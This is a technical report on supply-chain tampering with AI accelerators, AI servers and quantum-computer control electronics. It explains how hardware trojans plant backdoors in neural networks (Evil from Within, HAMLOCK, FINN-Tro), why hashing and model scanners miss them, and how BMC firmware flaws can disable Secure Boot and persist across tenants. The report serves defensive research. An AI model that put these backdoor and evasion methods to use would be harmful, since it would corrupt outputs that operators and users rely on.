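# Hardware and Firmware Supply-Chain Compromise in AI Accelerators and Quantum Computing Control Systems

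## The parts of AI servers and quantum computers, and who can alter them

A supply-chain compromise is a deliberate alteration of a component by someone who helps to design, make, ship, install or update it. Any computer can be compromised this way, but artificial intelligence (AI) servers and quantum computers depend on an unusually wide range of specialist suppliers, and no company makes every part of either machine. AI models run on accelerators, chips built for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks, most commonly graphics processing units (GPUs). Quantum computers hold information in qubits, tiny physical systems that obey quantum mechanics, and need racks of ordinary electronics to control and read them. Buyers mostly test whether what they receive works, but an altered machine can work normally until some chosen condition arises.

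### Inside an AI server

A neural network consists mostly of weights, the numbers adjusted during training. To run the network, an accelerator multiplies incoming data by those weights, layer after layer. The Rubin GPU, NVIDIA's 2026 generation, uses 336 billion transistors to do this. It holds the weights and intermediate results in 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips in the same package as the processor.

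A central processor prepares the work and keeps data moving. Switches connect the GPUs in a rack, and network cards connect the rack to the rest of the data centre. Many servers also contain a data processing unit (DPU), a programmable network card with its own processor, which handles traffic and storage. NVIDIA's current model has 64 processor cores, so it is a complete computer on the path of data entering and leaving the server. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of where to put security functions on AI hardware, favours the network card because it sits between the server and the network, a position that would also suit an attacker, and because a buyer can replace it with another maker's card, as Amazon does.

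The server board has a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer that lets administrators monitor, restart and update the server remotely, even when the main processor is off. Like nearly every other device in the server, the BMC runs firmware, low-level software that is stored on the device and runs beneath the operating system. NVIDIA's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.08.1* lists 21 firmware items for a single model of AI server. They include the start-up code of the main processor and the GPUs, and firmware for the BMC, network cards, GPU switches, solid-state drives and power supply. Some of the parts come from Broadcom, Intel, Delta and Micron. Several items belong to roots of trust, the small parts that everyone assumes are correct and that every later check starts from.

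The driver and the compiler are software that also determines what the accelerator does. The driver is the part of the operating system that programs use to reach the GPU, and on some GPUs it also loads the firmware. The compiler translates a model's operations into the accelerator's own instructions, so an altered compiler can change a computation even when the model file and the chip are unaltered.

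NVIDIA designs its chips but does not make them. According to NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026), TSMC and Samsung produce the silicon wafers, SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung supply the memory, and subcontractors such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet assemble, test and package the products. For the rack-sized Vera Rubin system, NVIDIA counts 300 partners and more than 350 factory sites in 30 countries.

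### One operation in a superconducting quantum computer

The most widely used type of quantum computer makes its qubits from superconducting circuits, which have no electrical resistance when they are cold enough. The National Academies' *Essential Hardware Components of a Quantum Computer* (2019) divides any such machine into four layers: an ordinary host computer, a control processor, a layer that converts digital commands into physical signals and back, and the qubits, which are the only layer that is not classical electronics.

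Suppose a program calls for a gate, a single operation, that flips one qubit from 0 to 1. A compiler on the host computer first translates the program into gates that the machine can perform and chooses which physical qubits to use. It relies on calibration data, the stored results of earlier measurements of how each qubit behaves. The data include the frequency, strength and length of the microwave pulse that produces each gate. Qubits and electronics drift, so operators repeat the calibration regularly. The National Academies note that the work more than doubles when the number of qubits doubles.

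The control processor then triggers the pulse. In current machines this processor is often a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuitry an engineer can rearrange by loading a new configuration file. *Classical Interfaces for Controlling Cryogenic Quantum Computing Technologies* (Brennan, Barbosa and colleagues, 2025) describes how a waveform generator produces the outline of the pulse at low frequency, and a mixer combines it with a carrier wave close to the qubit's own frequency, a few billion cycles per second. The qubit turns through an angle proportional to the area under that outline, so a pulse that is 1 per cent too strong turns a qubit by 181.8 degrees instead of 180.

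That small excess matters because quantum gates lack the noise immunity of digital circuits, which clean up their signals at every step so that a slightly low voltage still counts as a 1. The National Academies point out that the errors of successive quantum gates accumulate as the machine runs. An attacker who wants a wrong answer from an accelerator therefore has to change a bit somewhere, while in a quantum computer it may be enough to shift a voltage.

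The pulse travels from the generator down a cable into a dilution refrigerator, which keeps the qubit chip at about 20 thousandths of a degree above absolute zero. Attenuators along the cable weaken both the pulse and the thermal noise that would otherwise disturb the qubit. The coldest stage can remove at most about 30 millionths of a watt of heat, according to Brennan and colleagues' figures, so almost everything that handles the signal has to sit at the warmer stages above or outside the refrigerator. The pulse reaches the chip and turns the qubit within tens of nanoseconds.

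The electronics read the result by sending a second microwave tone to a resonator beside the qubit. The qubit's state slightly changes how the resonator responds, which alters the returning tone. This tone is extremely faint, so a chain of amplifiers, the first of them inside the refrigerator, strengthens it before a digitiser converts it to numbers and the FPGA classifies the result as 0 or 1.

The parts of this path can come from many suppliers. *Controlled Parity of Cooper Pair Tunneling in a Hybrid Superconducting Qubit* (2026) documents a laboratory set-up with attenuators from XMA and Mini-Circuits, filters from Mini-Circuits and Marki Microwave, and three successive amplifiers from Lincoln Laboratory, Low Noise Factory and Miteq. The set-up in *A Superconducting Qubit-Resonator Quantum Processor with Effective All-to-All Connectivity* (2025) gets more of its path from one supplier,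 with a single Zurich Instruments unit that both sends the pulses that drive the qubits and records the readout. Using fewer suppliers means trusting fewer people, but anyone who altered that unit could change an operation and also the measurement that would reveal the change.

Larger quantum computers also have a decoder, a classical program that infers which errors have occurred. Quantum error correction spreads the information of one logical qubit over many physical qubits and repeatedly makes check measurements on them. The decoder works from the results, called the syndrome, and has to keep pace with the qubits.

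Other quantum computer designs use different parts. Trapped-ion machines hold charged atoms in a vacuum with electromagnetic fields, drive them with lasers or microwaves, and read them with photon detectors. Neutral-atom machines hold uncharged atoms with focused laser light. Lasers, optics and vacuum equipment take over much of the role of the refrigerator and its microwave lines. These machines still need control electronics and software, as Constanza Vidal Bustamante explains in ChinaTalk's *The Quantum Industrial Base*.

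### Where someone can alter a part

Lists of the stages in a chip's life vary in length. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *NIST Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* gives the eight stages used by NIST, the US standards institute, from concept to end of life. A later list from NIST (2026) includes packaging and maintenance. For an attacker, the main difference between stages is that early access reaches many machines with uncertain destinations, while later access reaches fewer machines whose owners are known.

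Chip designers usually license some finished circuit blocks, such as memory interfaces, from other companies. Any extra logic in a block goes into every chip that uses it, and the licensee has no trusted copy to compare the block with. Design software then turns the engineers' description of the chip into a physical layout, and a tampered tool can add logic after the engineers have finished checking their work. *Can SOLARBURST go silicon?* (2026) demonstrates three such attacks from end to end using only open-source tools and libraries. The attacks are therefore practical in open-source design, but the demonstrations don't show how much harder they would be with the commercial tools used to design a leading accelerator.

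The foundry, the factory that prints the chip onto silicon, holds the complete layout, so someone there could add a hardware trojan, a malicious circuit. *LLMs and the Future of Chip Design* (2024) notes that hardware flaws found after fabrication usually cannot be patched. But Norem's guide to chip security, summarised in Critical Link's *Security Issues Throughout the IC Manufacturing Lifecycle* (2022), rates attacks at this stage as unlikely because they are expensive, they require great expertise, and the attacker does not know which product each chip will end up in. The last reason is weaker for AI accelerators than for general-purpose chips, because data-centre GPUs go into data centres and only a modest number of customers buy them in bulk.

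Packaging joins the processor to its memory stacks in one sealed unit, so an attacker at this stage can add or swap a piece of silicon where it is hard to see. Tampering during board assembly is cruder and easier. A worker can fit an extra or substitute component, or load altered firmware onto a genuine one. An attacker who intercepts a shipment has little time but can target a particular customer, because the label on the crate names the buyer.

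Installers have the time and permission to open the machine, connect it to the management network and set its first configuration. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of NVIDIA GPUs, lists what an attacker with that sort of control over a server can do to a GPU: reconfigure it with ordinary software tools or through the BMC, overwrite its start-up code, update its firmware, or remove the card from the machine. The control electronics of quantum computers fill whole racks, and Deshpande and Szefer (2025) argue in *What is Quantum Computer Security?* that this makes them easier to probe physically than the inside of a processor chip.

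Updates are an exception to the rule that reach declines with time. Whoever controls the update channel can reach every machine of a given model at once, long after the machines passed their delivery tests, and can remove the evidence with the next release. New firmware also does not always take effect when it arrives. According to NVIDIA's *DGX B300 Firmware Update Guide*, updates to the roots of trust and the programmable logic chips become active only after someone cuts the mains power, so the stored code and the running code can differ for a while. This is one reason for attestation, in which a device produces a signed report of the firmware it has loaded.

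Repair brings a spare or refurbished part into a machine that its owner already trusts. Quantum computers are repaired often. *SoK*, a survey of the quantum supply chain (Das, Chatterjee and Ghosh, 2023), describes systems that need constant servicing and recalibration, often by outside specialists, and that seldom have a backup to take over while someone examines a suspect part.

Adversaries at different stages can also work together. NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) rates the severity of trojan attacks that involve such collusion. A trojan inserted at the foundry is much more likely to succeed if the company that tests the chips is complicit.

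### Trigger and payload

An alteration that broke the machine at once would fail the first test, so hardware trojans usually have a trigger, which responds to some condition, and a payload, which does the harm once that condition holds. *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* (2026) distinguishes combinational triggers, which fire when certain signals inside the chip take certain values at the same moment, from sequential triggers, which need a series of events over many clock cycles and may just count them.

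Testing can easily miss a trojan whose trigger depends on a particular combination of 64 signals. If each signal were independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, the right combination would appear once in 2^64 random patterns on average, and a tester trying a billion patterns per second would need about 580 years to hit it. Real testers choose their patterns more carefully, but they choose them to exercise the intended circuit, which does not include the trigger. A trigger can also evade testing by using a counter that takes longer to reach its target than the test lasts. According to *TrojanLoC* (2025), trojan designers often place both the trigger and payload in small, rarely active modules, where simulation and testing are weakest.

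Firmware, drivers and compilers, like chips, can contain backdoors. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, and in software the trigger may be a date, a customer's name or a particular input.

*TrojanLoC* sorts trojans by the effect of their payload, which can change what the circuit computes, leak information, stop the device or slow it down. For AI and quantum machines, wrong results and stolen secrets matter most. *FAARM* (2025), a study of GPU firmware, describes an attack that can cause either. An attacker who already controls the driver loads malicious firmware, which can then copy data out of the GPU's protected memory or silently alter an AI model's outputs. *FAARM* calls altering the outputs the worse attack. There is a good case for that ranking, because a defender can watch the routes by which stolen data might leave the machine, but a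 wrong answer reaches the user who asked for it by the same route as a right one. The focus here is therefore on wrong results, and theft is covered where one compromise makes both possible.

### Implants, mistakes, faults and fakes

When a machine misbehaves, a deliberate implant is seldom the most likely explanation. The cause may be an accidental vulnerability, which is an unintended design mistake that someone may later exploit. It may be a random fault, in which wear, a manufacturing defect or stray radiation produces a wrong value. Engineers call this silent data corruption if no error signal accompanies it. Or it may be a counterfeit part, which is a fake, relabelled or recycled component sold for money by someone with no interest in the buyer's data. Counterfeits are not hard to find. In 2011 the US Government Accountability Office set up a fictitious company and asked for quotes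 on military-grade chips with nonexistent part numbers. It received 40 offers from vendors in China and obtained bogus parts from several of them.

A careful attacker can make an implant look like any of these, most simply a mistake. A missing check in firmware looks the same whether the programmer forgot it or left it out on purpose, and the programmer can always blame time pressure. Such mistakes are common. *Digital Twin for Secure Semiconductor Lifecycle Management* (2022) describes how designers under time pressure introduce vulnerabilities that verification engineers miss and other parties in the supply chain may then exploit. Tracing a flaw to its origin is therefore a research problem in itself, and even a perfect trace would show only who introduced the flaw, not whether they did so on purpose.

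An attacker who wants a chip to produce wrong results can make the errors look like random faults. A payload that occasionally corrupts a value looks like an ageing chip, and replacing the chip, which is the normal response, disposes of the evidence. A repeatable error is grounds for suspicion but not proof. A trojan misbehaves each time its trigger recurs, unlike radiation, but some defective chips also fail only on particular inputs. Tampering is easier to hide in quantum computers because everyone expects them to drift. Deshpande and Szefer cite an attack that changes a hardware configuration file under the guise of routine pulse calibration.

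Finally, a counterfeit part can hide deliberate tampering even after an inspector discovers that it is fake. Fraud is a sufficient explanation, so the investigation may end without anyone checking whether the part does anything besides fail early.

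## Malicious circuits in AI accelerators

Trojans in ordinary chips often attack a circuit with a known job, such as the one that generates encryption keys. An accelerator multiplies and adds numbers whose meaning depends on the model, which the chip's designers may never see. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer therefore has to work out which of billions of multiplications to change. Since 2018, researchers have proposed several ways to do this, which differ mainly in how much the attacker needs to know about the model and when they need to know it.

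### A trojan for a network known in advance

*Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (Clements and Lao, 2018) presents what it describes as the first hardware trojans for neural networks. In its scenario, a company trains a network, hardwires the weights into a chip for speed, and sends the design to an outside factory. The factory then has the architecture and every weight, but not the training or test data.

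The attacker chooses one image in advance, runs it through a copy of the network and records the values that arrive at one of the layers. A search algorithm then looks for a few neurons in that layer whose outputs, if changed, would make the later layers produce a wrong answer. (A neuron multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results.) The trigger circuit detects the recorded values, and the payload changes the outputs of those neurons. In tests on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Clements and Lao had to modify an average of 0.03 per cent of the neurons in one layer of a seven-layer network. The network's answers to the test images did not change.

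This attack works only if the network is final before the chip goes to the factory. Most accelerators run whatever model a customer loads, and that model often hasn't been trained when the chip is made. The attacker must also be able to show the device the single image that triggers the trojan.

### A trojan that the attacker programs after delivery

Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2023), in *Evil from Within*, removed the need to know the model in advance by leaving the trojan empty at first. Their example is a self-driving car that recognises traffic signs, and the attack has four stages:

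1. Someone who designs, supplies or manufactures the accelerator adds a circuit that can replace selected weights as they enter the chip. The circuit holds no replacement weights yet, so it has no effect on any model.
2. Once the car is on the road, the attacker extracts its model and calculates a backdoor for it. The backdoor is a small set of weight changes that makes the model read a stop sign as "right of way" whenever a certain pattern appears in the picture.
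3. The attacker loads the changed weights into the trojan, for example through an over-the-air update or during an inspection at a workshop. Every car of a model line could contain the trojan while the attacker arms only a few of them.
4. The car's software sends the original model to the accelerator piece by piece, and the trojan replaces the chosen weights just before the computation.

Different people can carry out the stages without knowing the details of each other's work.

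An accelerator cannot hold a whole model at once, and a trojan with a large memory would be conspicuous, so the backdoor has to consist of very few weights. Warnecke and colleagues retrained only the last layer of the network and penalised every change, using 30 photographs of stop signs in their own city instead of the original training data. Accelerators usually work with quantised weights, which software has rounded to small whole numbers on a common scale. Minimising only the number of changes produced a backdoor with just two, but they were so large that they stretched the scale and altered 43,739 weights after rounding. A method that also kept the changes small needed seven, and the other weights were unchanged after rounding.

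The researchers tested the trojan in a commercial Xilinx accelerator core running on an FPGA, a reconfigurable chip. Rounding had weakened the backdoor, so they raised the number of changed weights to 30, which they report as 0.069 per cent of the parameters. That percentage appears to refer to the last layer, which has roughly 44,000 weights, and the share of the whole network would be far smaller. The trigger pattern covered 6.25 per cent of the image. The trojan added 0.24 per cent to the core's circuitry and no delay. Accuracy on ordinary signs stayed at about 94 per cent, the same as for the unaltered model after rounding.

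The backdoor worked on 78.15 per cent of the triggered images, and adding more weights raised the rate only to about 83 per cent. That rate would still be dangerous in a system that recognises stop signs, but the paper's description of the backdoor as reliable is somewhat too strong.

The FPGA also made the experiment easier than a real attack on a fixed chip, because the researchers could deliver the changed weights by loading a new configuration file. On a fixed chip, the trojan would need a hidden channel to receive them, which Warnecke and colleagues describe but did not build. They expect the attack to work on chips such as Google's TPU, which has a similar architecture.

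### Why hashing the model file finds nothing

A neuron with two inputs shows how the weight swap escapes notice. Suppose its weights in the model file are (2, 0). For the input (1, 0), it outputs 1 × 2 + 0 × 0 = 2. Now suppose a trojan replaces the weights with (2, 9) inside the chip. The output for (1, 0) is still 1 × 2 + 0 × 9 = 2, because the altered weight is multiplied by zero. For the input (1, 1), however, the original weights give 2 and the replacements give 11.

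If the second input is 0 for every ordinary picture and 1 only when a particular sticker is in view, a tester can run any number of ordinary pictures without seeing a difference.

A careful operator will also compute the model file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file changes, and compare it with the one the developer published. Here the fingerprints match, because the file contains (2, 0), as does the copy in the server's memory. Repeating the check during the computation would give the same result, because the 9 exists only inside the accelerator. Encrypting the model would not help either, since the accelerator has to work with the decrypted weights.

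Comparing outputs is more promising than comparing files. Warnecke and colleagues suggest running the same inputs through the accelerator and through a software copy of the quantised model. In the example, this would expose the trojan as soon as someone tried the input (1, 1), but a tester who doesn't know the trigger has no particular reason to try it. They also suggest shuffling the order in which weights enter the chip. The trojan could then no longer locate the weights it is meant to replace, which would disable it but not reveal that it is there.

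### HAMLOCK: half in the model, half in the chip

A trojan that swaps weights has to store the replacements and recognise where they belong. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo et al., 2025) shifts most of this work to the model. USENIX Security accepted a revised version for 2026.

In the example, the model file itself now contains the weights (2, 9), but the rest of the network hardly depends on that neuron. The input (1, 1) makes the neuron output 11 on any hardware, and on a normal chip the model's final answer is still correct. On a malicious chip, one small circuit checks whether the neuron's value is unusually high, and if it is, another adds a large amount to the score of the attacker's chosen class.

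The attacker changes at most three neurons. The one-neuron version uses the first layer, where a neuron can respond directly to the pixels of the trigger, a 3-by-3-pixel square. The three-neuron version spreads the neurons over randomly chosen layers, and the attack activates only if all three values are high. This hides the attack from a defender who inspects first-layer neurons one by one.

Like HAMLOCK, the earlier Hu-Fu attack, which Li and colleagues published in 2018, was divided between model and chip. According to Amgain and colleagues, Hu-Fu reserved a large part of the network for the malicious behaviour (five of the nine weights in each small filter of one model) and often needed someone with physical access to activate it through a wire on the device.

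Amgain and colleagues tested HAMLOCK on four standard image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), GTSRB (German traffic signs), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (photographs in a thousand classes). The success rate is the share of triggered images that received the attacker's label, and the loss is the largest fall in accuracy on clean images, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Success, one neuron | Success, three neurons | Largest loss on clean images |
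|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 100% | 0.4 |
| GTSRB | 100% | 96.8–97.0% | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 93.6–96.0% | 1.8 |
| ImageNet | 100% | 93.0–97.0% | 2.8 |

Without the malicious chip, the altered models gave the attacker's label to at most 0.6 per cent of triggered images. The loss on ImageNet is large enough for someone with the original model to notice, but a customer who downloads the altered model has nothing to compare it with.

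Hashing works no better here than against Warnecke and colleagues' trojan, even though the altered file differs from an honest one. If the victim downloads a model that the attacker has already altered, the published fingerprint matches the altered file. If the victim trains the model and sends it to a dishonest manufacturer, the manufacturer alters it afterwards, and Amgain and colleagues consider it practically impossible for the customer to read the weights back out of the finished device.

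Model scanners did no better at detecting HAMLOCK. Neural Cleanse, which searches for a small pattern that flips a model's answers, and MNTD, which looks for statistical abnormalities in the network, flagged none of the HAMLOCK models. They also missed the models with an ordinary software backdoor that the researchers used for comparison, so these results are weak evidence that HAMLOCK is harder to detect. IBD-PSC and TED, which examine individual inputs, provide a fairer test. They caught between 81 and 100 per cent of the inputs that triggered the software backdoor, but flagged HAMLOCK's triggered images about as often as clean ones. The HAMLOCK model on its own labels the triggered images correctly, so there was no malicious behaviour for them to detect.

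Retraining also failed to remove the backdoor. The one-neuron version kept its 100 per cent success rate even when the defenders had examples of the real trigger. The model already gave the correct label for those images, so retraining had nothing to correct.

A customer can also test the finished device with its chip, where the wrong answers do appear. STRIP and BBCaL, two methods that need only inputs and outputs, did little better than guessing in this setting. They did about as poorly against the ordinary backdoor, so a better method of this kind might still catch HAMLOCK.

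The evidence that the circuits themselves are hard to find is weaker. Amgain and colleagues did not try the usual hardware tests, which they consider impractical against such a small trojan. They estimated its size with commercial design software for a 45-nanometre process. The circuits take up 71 to 100 square micrometres regardless of the accelerator, at most 0.10 per cent of the chip area. The extra power was as low as 0.01 per cent on the largest of the three accelerators but reached 3.39 per cent on the most compact one, so a power measurement might detect the trojan on a small chip. Other researchers' trojans are similarly small on real FPGAs. *Input-Triggered Hardware Trojan Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) concerns networks whose neurons communicate in pulses. Its trojan raised the number of lookup tables, the basic logic units of an FPGA, from 44,704 to 44,766, and when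 active it made a network that recognises playing-card suits answer "Hearts" every time.

### Sabotage without knowledge of the model

An attacker who only wants the accelerator to produce bad outputs does not need to know the model and needs only one opportunity to tamper.

In *FINN-Tro*, Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut (2026) put a trojan into FINN, an open-source tool that turns a trained network into an accelerator design for an FPGA. The altered tool adds a counter and a payload to the last layer, and leaves the model and its weights unchanged. Like the tampered design tools in *Can SOLARBURST go silicon?*, this compromises chips whose designers did nothing wrong. FINN checks its output against a reference, but it uses a single input and resets the design for each check, so the counter never gets high enough to trigger the payload.

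The researchers ran six variants on a real FPGA board with two image classifiers. The worst one forced every answer after the fifth image into the same class, which cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 84.19 to 10.00 per cent, no better than chance. The mildest, which interfered with every fifth image, reduced accuracy by only 0.90 points. Even a short acceptance test would reveal the severe variant, but Ahmed and colleagues point out that a real attacker would set the counter higher. *Tiny Changes, Big Drops* (2026) describes six trojans that tamper with a small image classifier's weights so that its accuracy declines gradually, in the worst case to 15.2 per cent. The trojans needed about 0.30 per cent more logic.

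*Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (Heidary and Joardar, 2026) describes an attack that needs no extra circuit. An adder gives the same sum whatever the order of its inputs, so a dishonest factory can swap the input wires without affecting the output. But the swap changes which transistors spend most of their time under electrical stress, and stressed transistors slow down over the years. Once the extra wear uses up the safety margin that manufacturers leave for normal ageing, some multiplications do not finish in time and the chip produces wrong results.

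In simulations with a margin for four years of normal ageing, accuracy after four years fell by an average of 51 per cent for image networks, 26 per cent for a network that classifies chemical compounds, and 14 per cent for the language model BERT. A functional test at delivery cannot find the errors because they have not yet appeared. However, the attacker cannot choose which wrong answers the accelerator gives. Accuracy also held steady during the first years, so an operator that replaces its accelerators early might see little harm.

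### Stealing weights from analogue accelerators

A trojan can also leak the model instead of corrupting it. *Hardware Trojans in eNVM Neuromorphic Devices* (Wu, Sreekumar and colleagues, 2023) studied experimental accelerators that compute with analogue currents. Such a chip stores each weight as the conductance of a memory cell, which determines how much current flows through the cell at a given voltage. The inputs are applied as voltages, so the current through each cell is proportional to the input multiplied by the weight, and the currents from many cells add up on a shared wire.

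Larger weights draw more current, so the chip's power consumption carries information about them. This information is normally hard to extract because many cells and converters are active at once. A specially prepared input image triggers Wu and colleagues' trojan, which leaves only one converter active, processing the current from a single cell. The attacker measures the power consumption, compares it with reference measurements, and moves on to the next cell. In a simulation of a small digit-recognition network, this method recovered more than 90 per cent of the weights.

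The attack needs someone to insert the trojan and someone with a device on a test bench. The second person could be an ordinary buyer with the right activation code. Its use against today's data centres is doubtful because it depends on analogue storage, while GPUs and TPUs compute digitally. In 2023, Wu and colleagues had to simulate a generic design with analogue storage because no commercial one was openly available.

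### What each attack requires

| Work | Where the attacker needs access | Effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clements and Lao | Chip design that already contains the network | Wrong answer for one chosen image | Digit classifiers |
| Warnecke and colleagues | Chip design, then the deployed device | Wrong answer for any image with the trigger | Traffic-sign classifier on an FPGA |
| Amgain and colleagues | Chip design or factory, plus the model | Wrong answer for any image with the trigger | Image classifiers; circuit size from design software |
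| Ahmed and colleagues | Accelerator build tool | Lower accuracy after a set count | Image classifiers on an FPGA |
| Heidary and Joardar | Chip design or factory | Lower accuracy after several years | Simulation |
| Wu and colleagues | Chip design or factory, then a device's power supply | Stolen weights | Simulation |

Attacks that need only one point of access are crude. To choose which wrong answer a model gives, an attacker has to know the model, and for a general-purpose accelerator this means either regaining access to the chip after it has left the factory or controlling the model as well. Warnecke and colleagues acknowledge that their attack takes considerable resources, but think that states and multinational corporations have them.

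The second access is easier if the attacker knows that the customer runs an open-weight model, because anyone can download the model and the attacker can skip the extraction. The backdoor may also survive minor updates to the model, since those in Warnecke and colleagues' tests still had a high success rate after 20 further rounds of training. An entirely new model, however, needs a new backdoor and another chance to load it. An attacker with that access to the machine may also have simpler options, such as altering firmware or drivers. The main advantage of the trojan is that it leaves the software and the model file unchanged.

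None of these demonstrations used a data-centre GPU. Amgain and colleagues exclude GPUs because their subject is the specialised low-power chips in devices such as cars and sensors. Their exclusion doesn't show that the attack would fail on a GPU, but there are reasons to expect difficulties. On an accelerator that runs many models, the neurons that carry the signal have to run on the infected part of the chip. Amgain and colleagues assume that the hardware vendor also controls the compiler and can arrange this. A dishonest foundry that makes GPUs for NVIDIA does not write NVIDIA's compiler, so it would need an accomplice or a different design. The trojan in the Xilinx core recognises its target weights by their memory addresses, which would be unreliable on a shared GPU, where software keeps placing different models in different parts of memory.

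Researchers have shown that these trojans are feasible, but they have not demonstrated them in the machines that run the largest models. Amgain and colleagues acknowledge that there are no widespread reports of such trojans in real accelerators.

### Language models

Nearly all of these experiments used image classifiers, which choose one label from a fixed list. Little has been published on trojans in the hardware that runs language models. Heidary and Joardar's result for BERT comes close, but their model classified sentences as positive or negative rather than generating text. Ahmed and colleagues cite a 2026 article in *IEEE Micro* by Dharavath and colleagues on trojans in accelerators for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They report that its trojans caused severe accuracy losses with very little extra hardware, which is again sabotage. *Surveying the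 Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) states that trojans in GPUs or TPUs could corrupt models or insert backdoors, but bases this on earlier literature.

The most relevant evidence about what a payload could do comes from *CacheTrap* (2025), an attack that involves no trojan. It flips selected bits in a language model's key-value cache while the model is running, which can switch on a behaviour the attacker has chosen without changing the weights or the input. The cache is the working memory that holds intermediate results for the text so far. The attacker can look for suitable bits beforehand in a public copy of the model. If such a small change is enough, a trojan with access to the cache might also be able to make it, though nobody seems to have built one.

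In Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* (2026), Swarup Bhunia, a co-author of *HAMLOCK*, said that the attack's method of monitoring neurons should generalise to language models on FPGAs and custom chips, with different payloads. He added that his group is working on such attacks. As of late 2026, there appears to be no published hardware trojan that makes a large language model write what an attacker wants.

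Moving from images to text would make some parts of the attack easier. A language model also ends its computation with a list of scores, one for each possible next word or word fragment, so a circuit could raise one score in the same way. Delivering the trigger is simpler too, because many language models read web pages and emails that an outsider can write, whereas an attacker has to physically put a sticker on a traffic sign. But forcing one word usually achieves much less than forcing one label, and an attacker who wants a whole false sentence has to steer many steps in a row. Large models also run across many accelerators, so the neuron that signals the trigger and the score that the payload has to change may be on different chips.

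*Secure eFPGA-Enabled Edge LLM Inference* (2026) proposes combining fixed circuitry with a reconfigurable block in language-model accelerators for small devices, partly to protect against supply-chain tampering.

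## Compromised firmware in AI servers

An attacker must insert a hardware trojan into a chip before or during manufacture, but can change firmware at any point in a server's life, often over a network, without altering the chips or the model file. Researchers have also made more progress attacking language models through firmware than through trojans. In October 2026, the security firm Eclypsium changed a model's answers by altering a server's memory from outside its operating system.

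### From power-on to a running model

When someone plugs in an AI server, the baseboard management controller (BMC) starts first. In *Lights Out*, a conference talk on BMC security, Moore (2026) describes the BMC as a separate machine with its own processor, memory, storage, user accounts and operating system. Before the BMC loads its firmware, a root of trust checks that the firmware is genuine. The root of trust is a dedicated chip on some boards and permanent code inside the BMC on others.

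The main processor starts only when an administrator turns the server on. A small security processor inside the same chip first checks the start-up code. AMD describes this arrangement for its business PCs, and server processors also use it. The start-up code then sets up the memory and finds the attached devices. If a setting called Secure Boot is on, the start-up code runs only operating system loaders that have a valid signature. The loader checks the kernel, the core of the operating system, and the kernel can check the drivers.

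Meanwhile, the GPUs and the data processing unit (DPU) start from their own firmware. Finally, the GPU driver finishes setting up the GPUs, and a program copies the model's weights from storage into GPU memory.

| Code | What checks it at start-up | Location |
|---|---|---|
| BMC firmware | Root of trust on the board or in the BMC | Memory chip reserved for the BMC |
| Main processor's start-up code | Security processor inside the main processor | Memory chip on the board, which the BMC can often rewrite |
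| Operating system | Start-up code, if Secure Boot is on | The server's disks |
| DPU firmware and operating system | Permanent code in the DPU | Storage on the DPU |
| GPU firmware | Permanent code in the GPU | Memory chip on the GPU card, plus files that the driver may load |

Each device checks its own code but usually does not verify the other devices in the server. Secure Boot on the main processor does not check the firmware in the BMC, the DPU or the power supply. Moore points out that the BMC requests a description from every component on the board's management bus and accepts the reply without authenticating the component. A counterfeit part or a second-hand adapter card could therefore send the BMC malformed data.

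The checks also run only at start-up, so they don't detect code altered in memory afterward. Measured boot, which records a fingerprint of each stage so that the server can report it later, has the same limit.

### The management controller

Security software usually runs inside the operating system and monitors what happens there. It does not monitor the baseboard management controller (BMC), which has more control over the machine. The BMC can switch the power, act as keyboard and screen, supply a start-up disk and write new firmware. On some Dell servers, according to Moore, it also presents virtual disks at start-up, and the main processor runs the code on them before the operating system loads.

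NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how the company's security researchers analysed a widely used BMC firmware package made by American Megatrends (AMI) without its source code. Moore dates the work to 2023. The team found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits for nine, including one that let an attacker run code before logging in. The firmware lacked several standard protections against such attacks.

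The researchers then used the BMC's remote keyboard and screen to change the server's start-up settings, which gave them a command line on its operating system without a password. Secure Boot was off on that machine, but they showed that they could disable it by using the BMC to write directly to the memory chip that holds the start-up settings. AMI patched the flaws. The Secure Boot result matters beyond those flaws because it means that a check on the operating system can depend on a setting that another computer on the same board can change.

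Reinstalling the operating system, the usual way to clean a compromised server, rewrites only the server's disks. The firmware of the baseboard management controller (BMC) is on a different chip, so malicious code there survives both a reinstallation and a change of disks. A firmware update should overwrite the code, but the BMC often installs the update and reports the resulting version number itself, so a compromised BMC can fake both. Moore cites iLOBleed, an implant that researchers found in HPE controllers in 2021, which simulated firmware upgrades and stayed in place.

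This persistence matters most when a server passes from one customer to the next, as happens with the bare-metal servers that many AI companies rent. These are whole physical machines without a virtualisation layer between the customer and the hardware. Eclypsium's *GPUHammer Vulnerability* describes Cloudborne, a weakness the company reported in 2019. An attacker could plant malicious code in a rented server's BMC firmware, where it would remain for the next customer. A previous tenant therefore has much the same opportunity as a dishonest repair technician. Providers can rewrite the firmware between customers, but this works reliably only if the rewriting does not depend on the BMC that may be compromised.

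An outsider first has to reach a BMC. Operators are supposed to keep BMCs on an isolated network, but many don't. Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Lava found 36,872 of them on the public internet. Of these, 24,650 sent out a scrambled form of a password before login, allowing an attacker to try to guess the password offline. Most of the controllers were in hardware from Supermicro, a common supplier of GPU servers. Supermicro's factory passwords are ten capital letters, which allows about 141 trillion combinations, and eight GPUs could try them all in an estimated hour.

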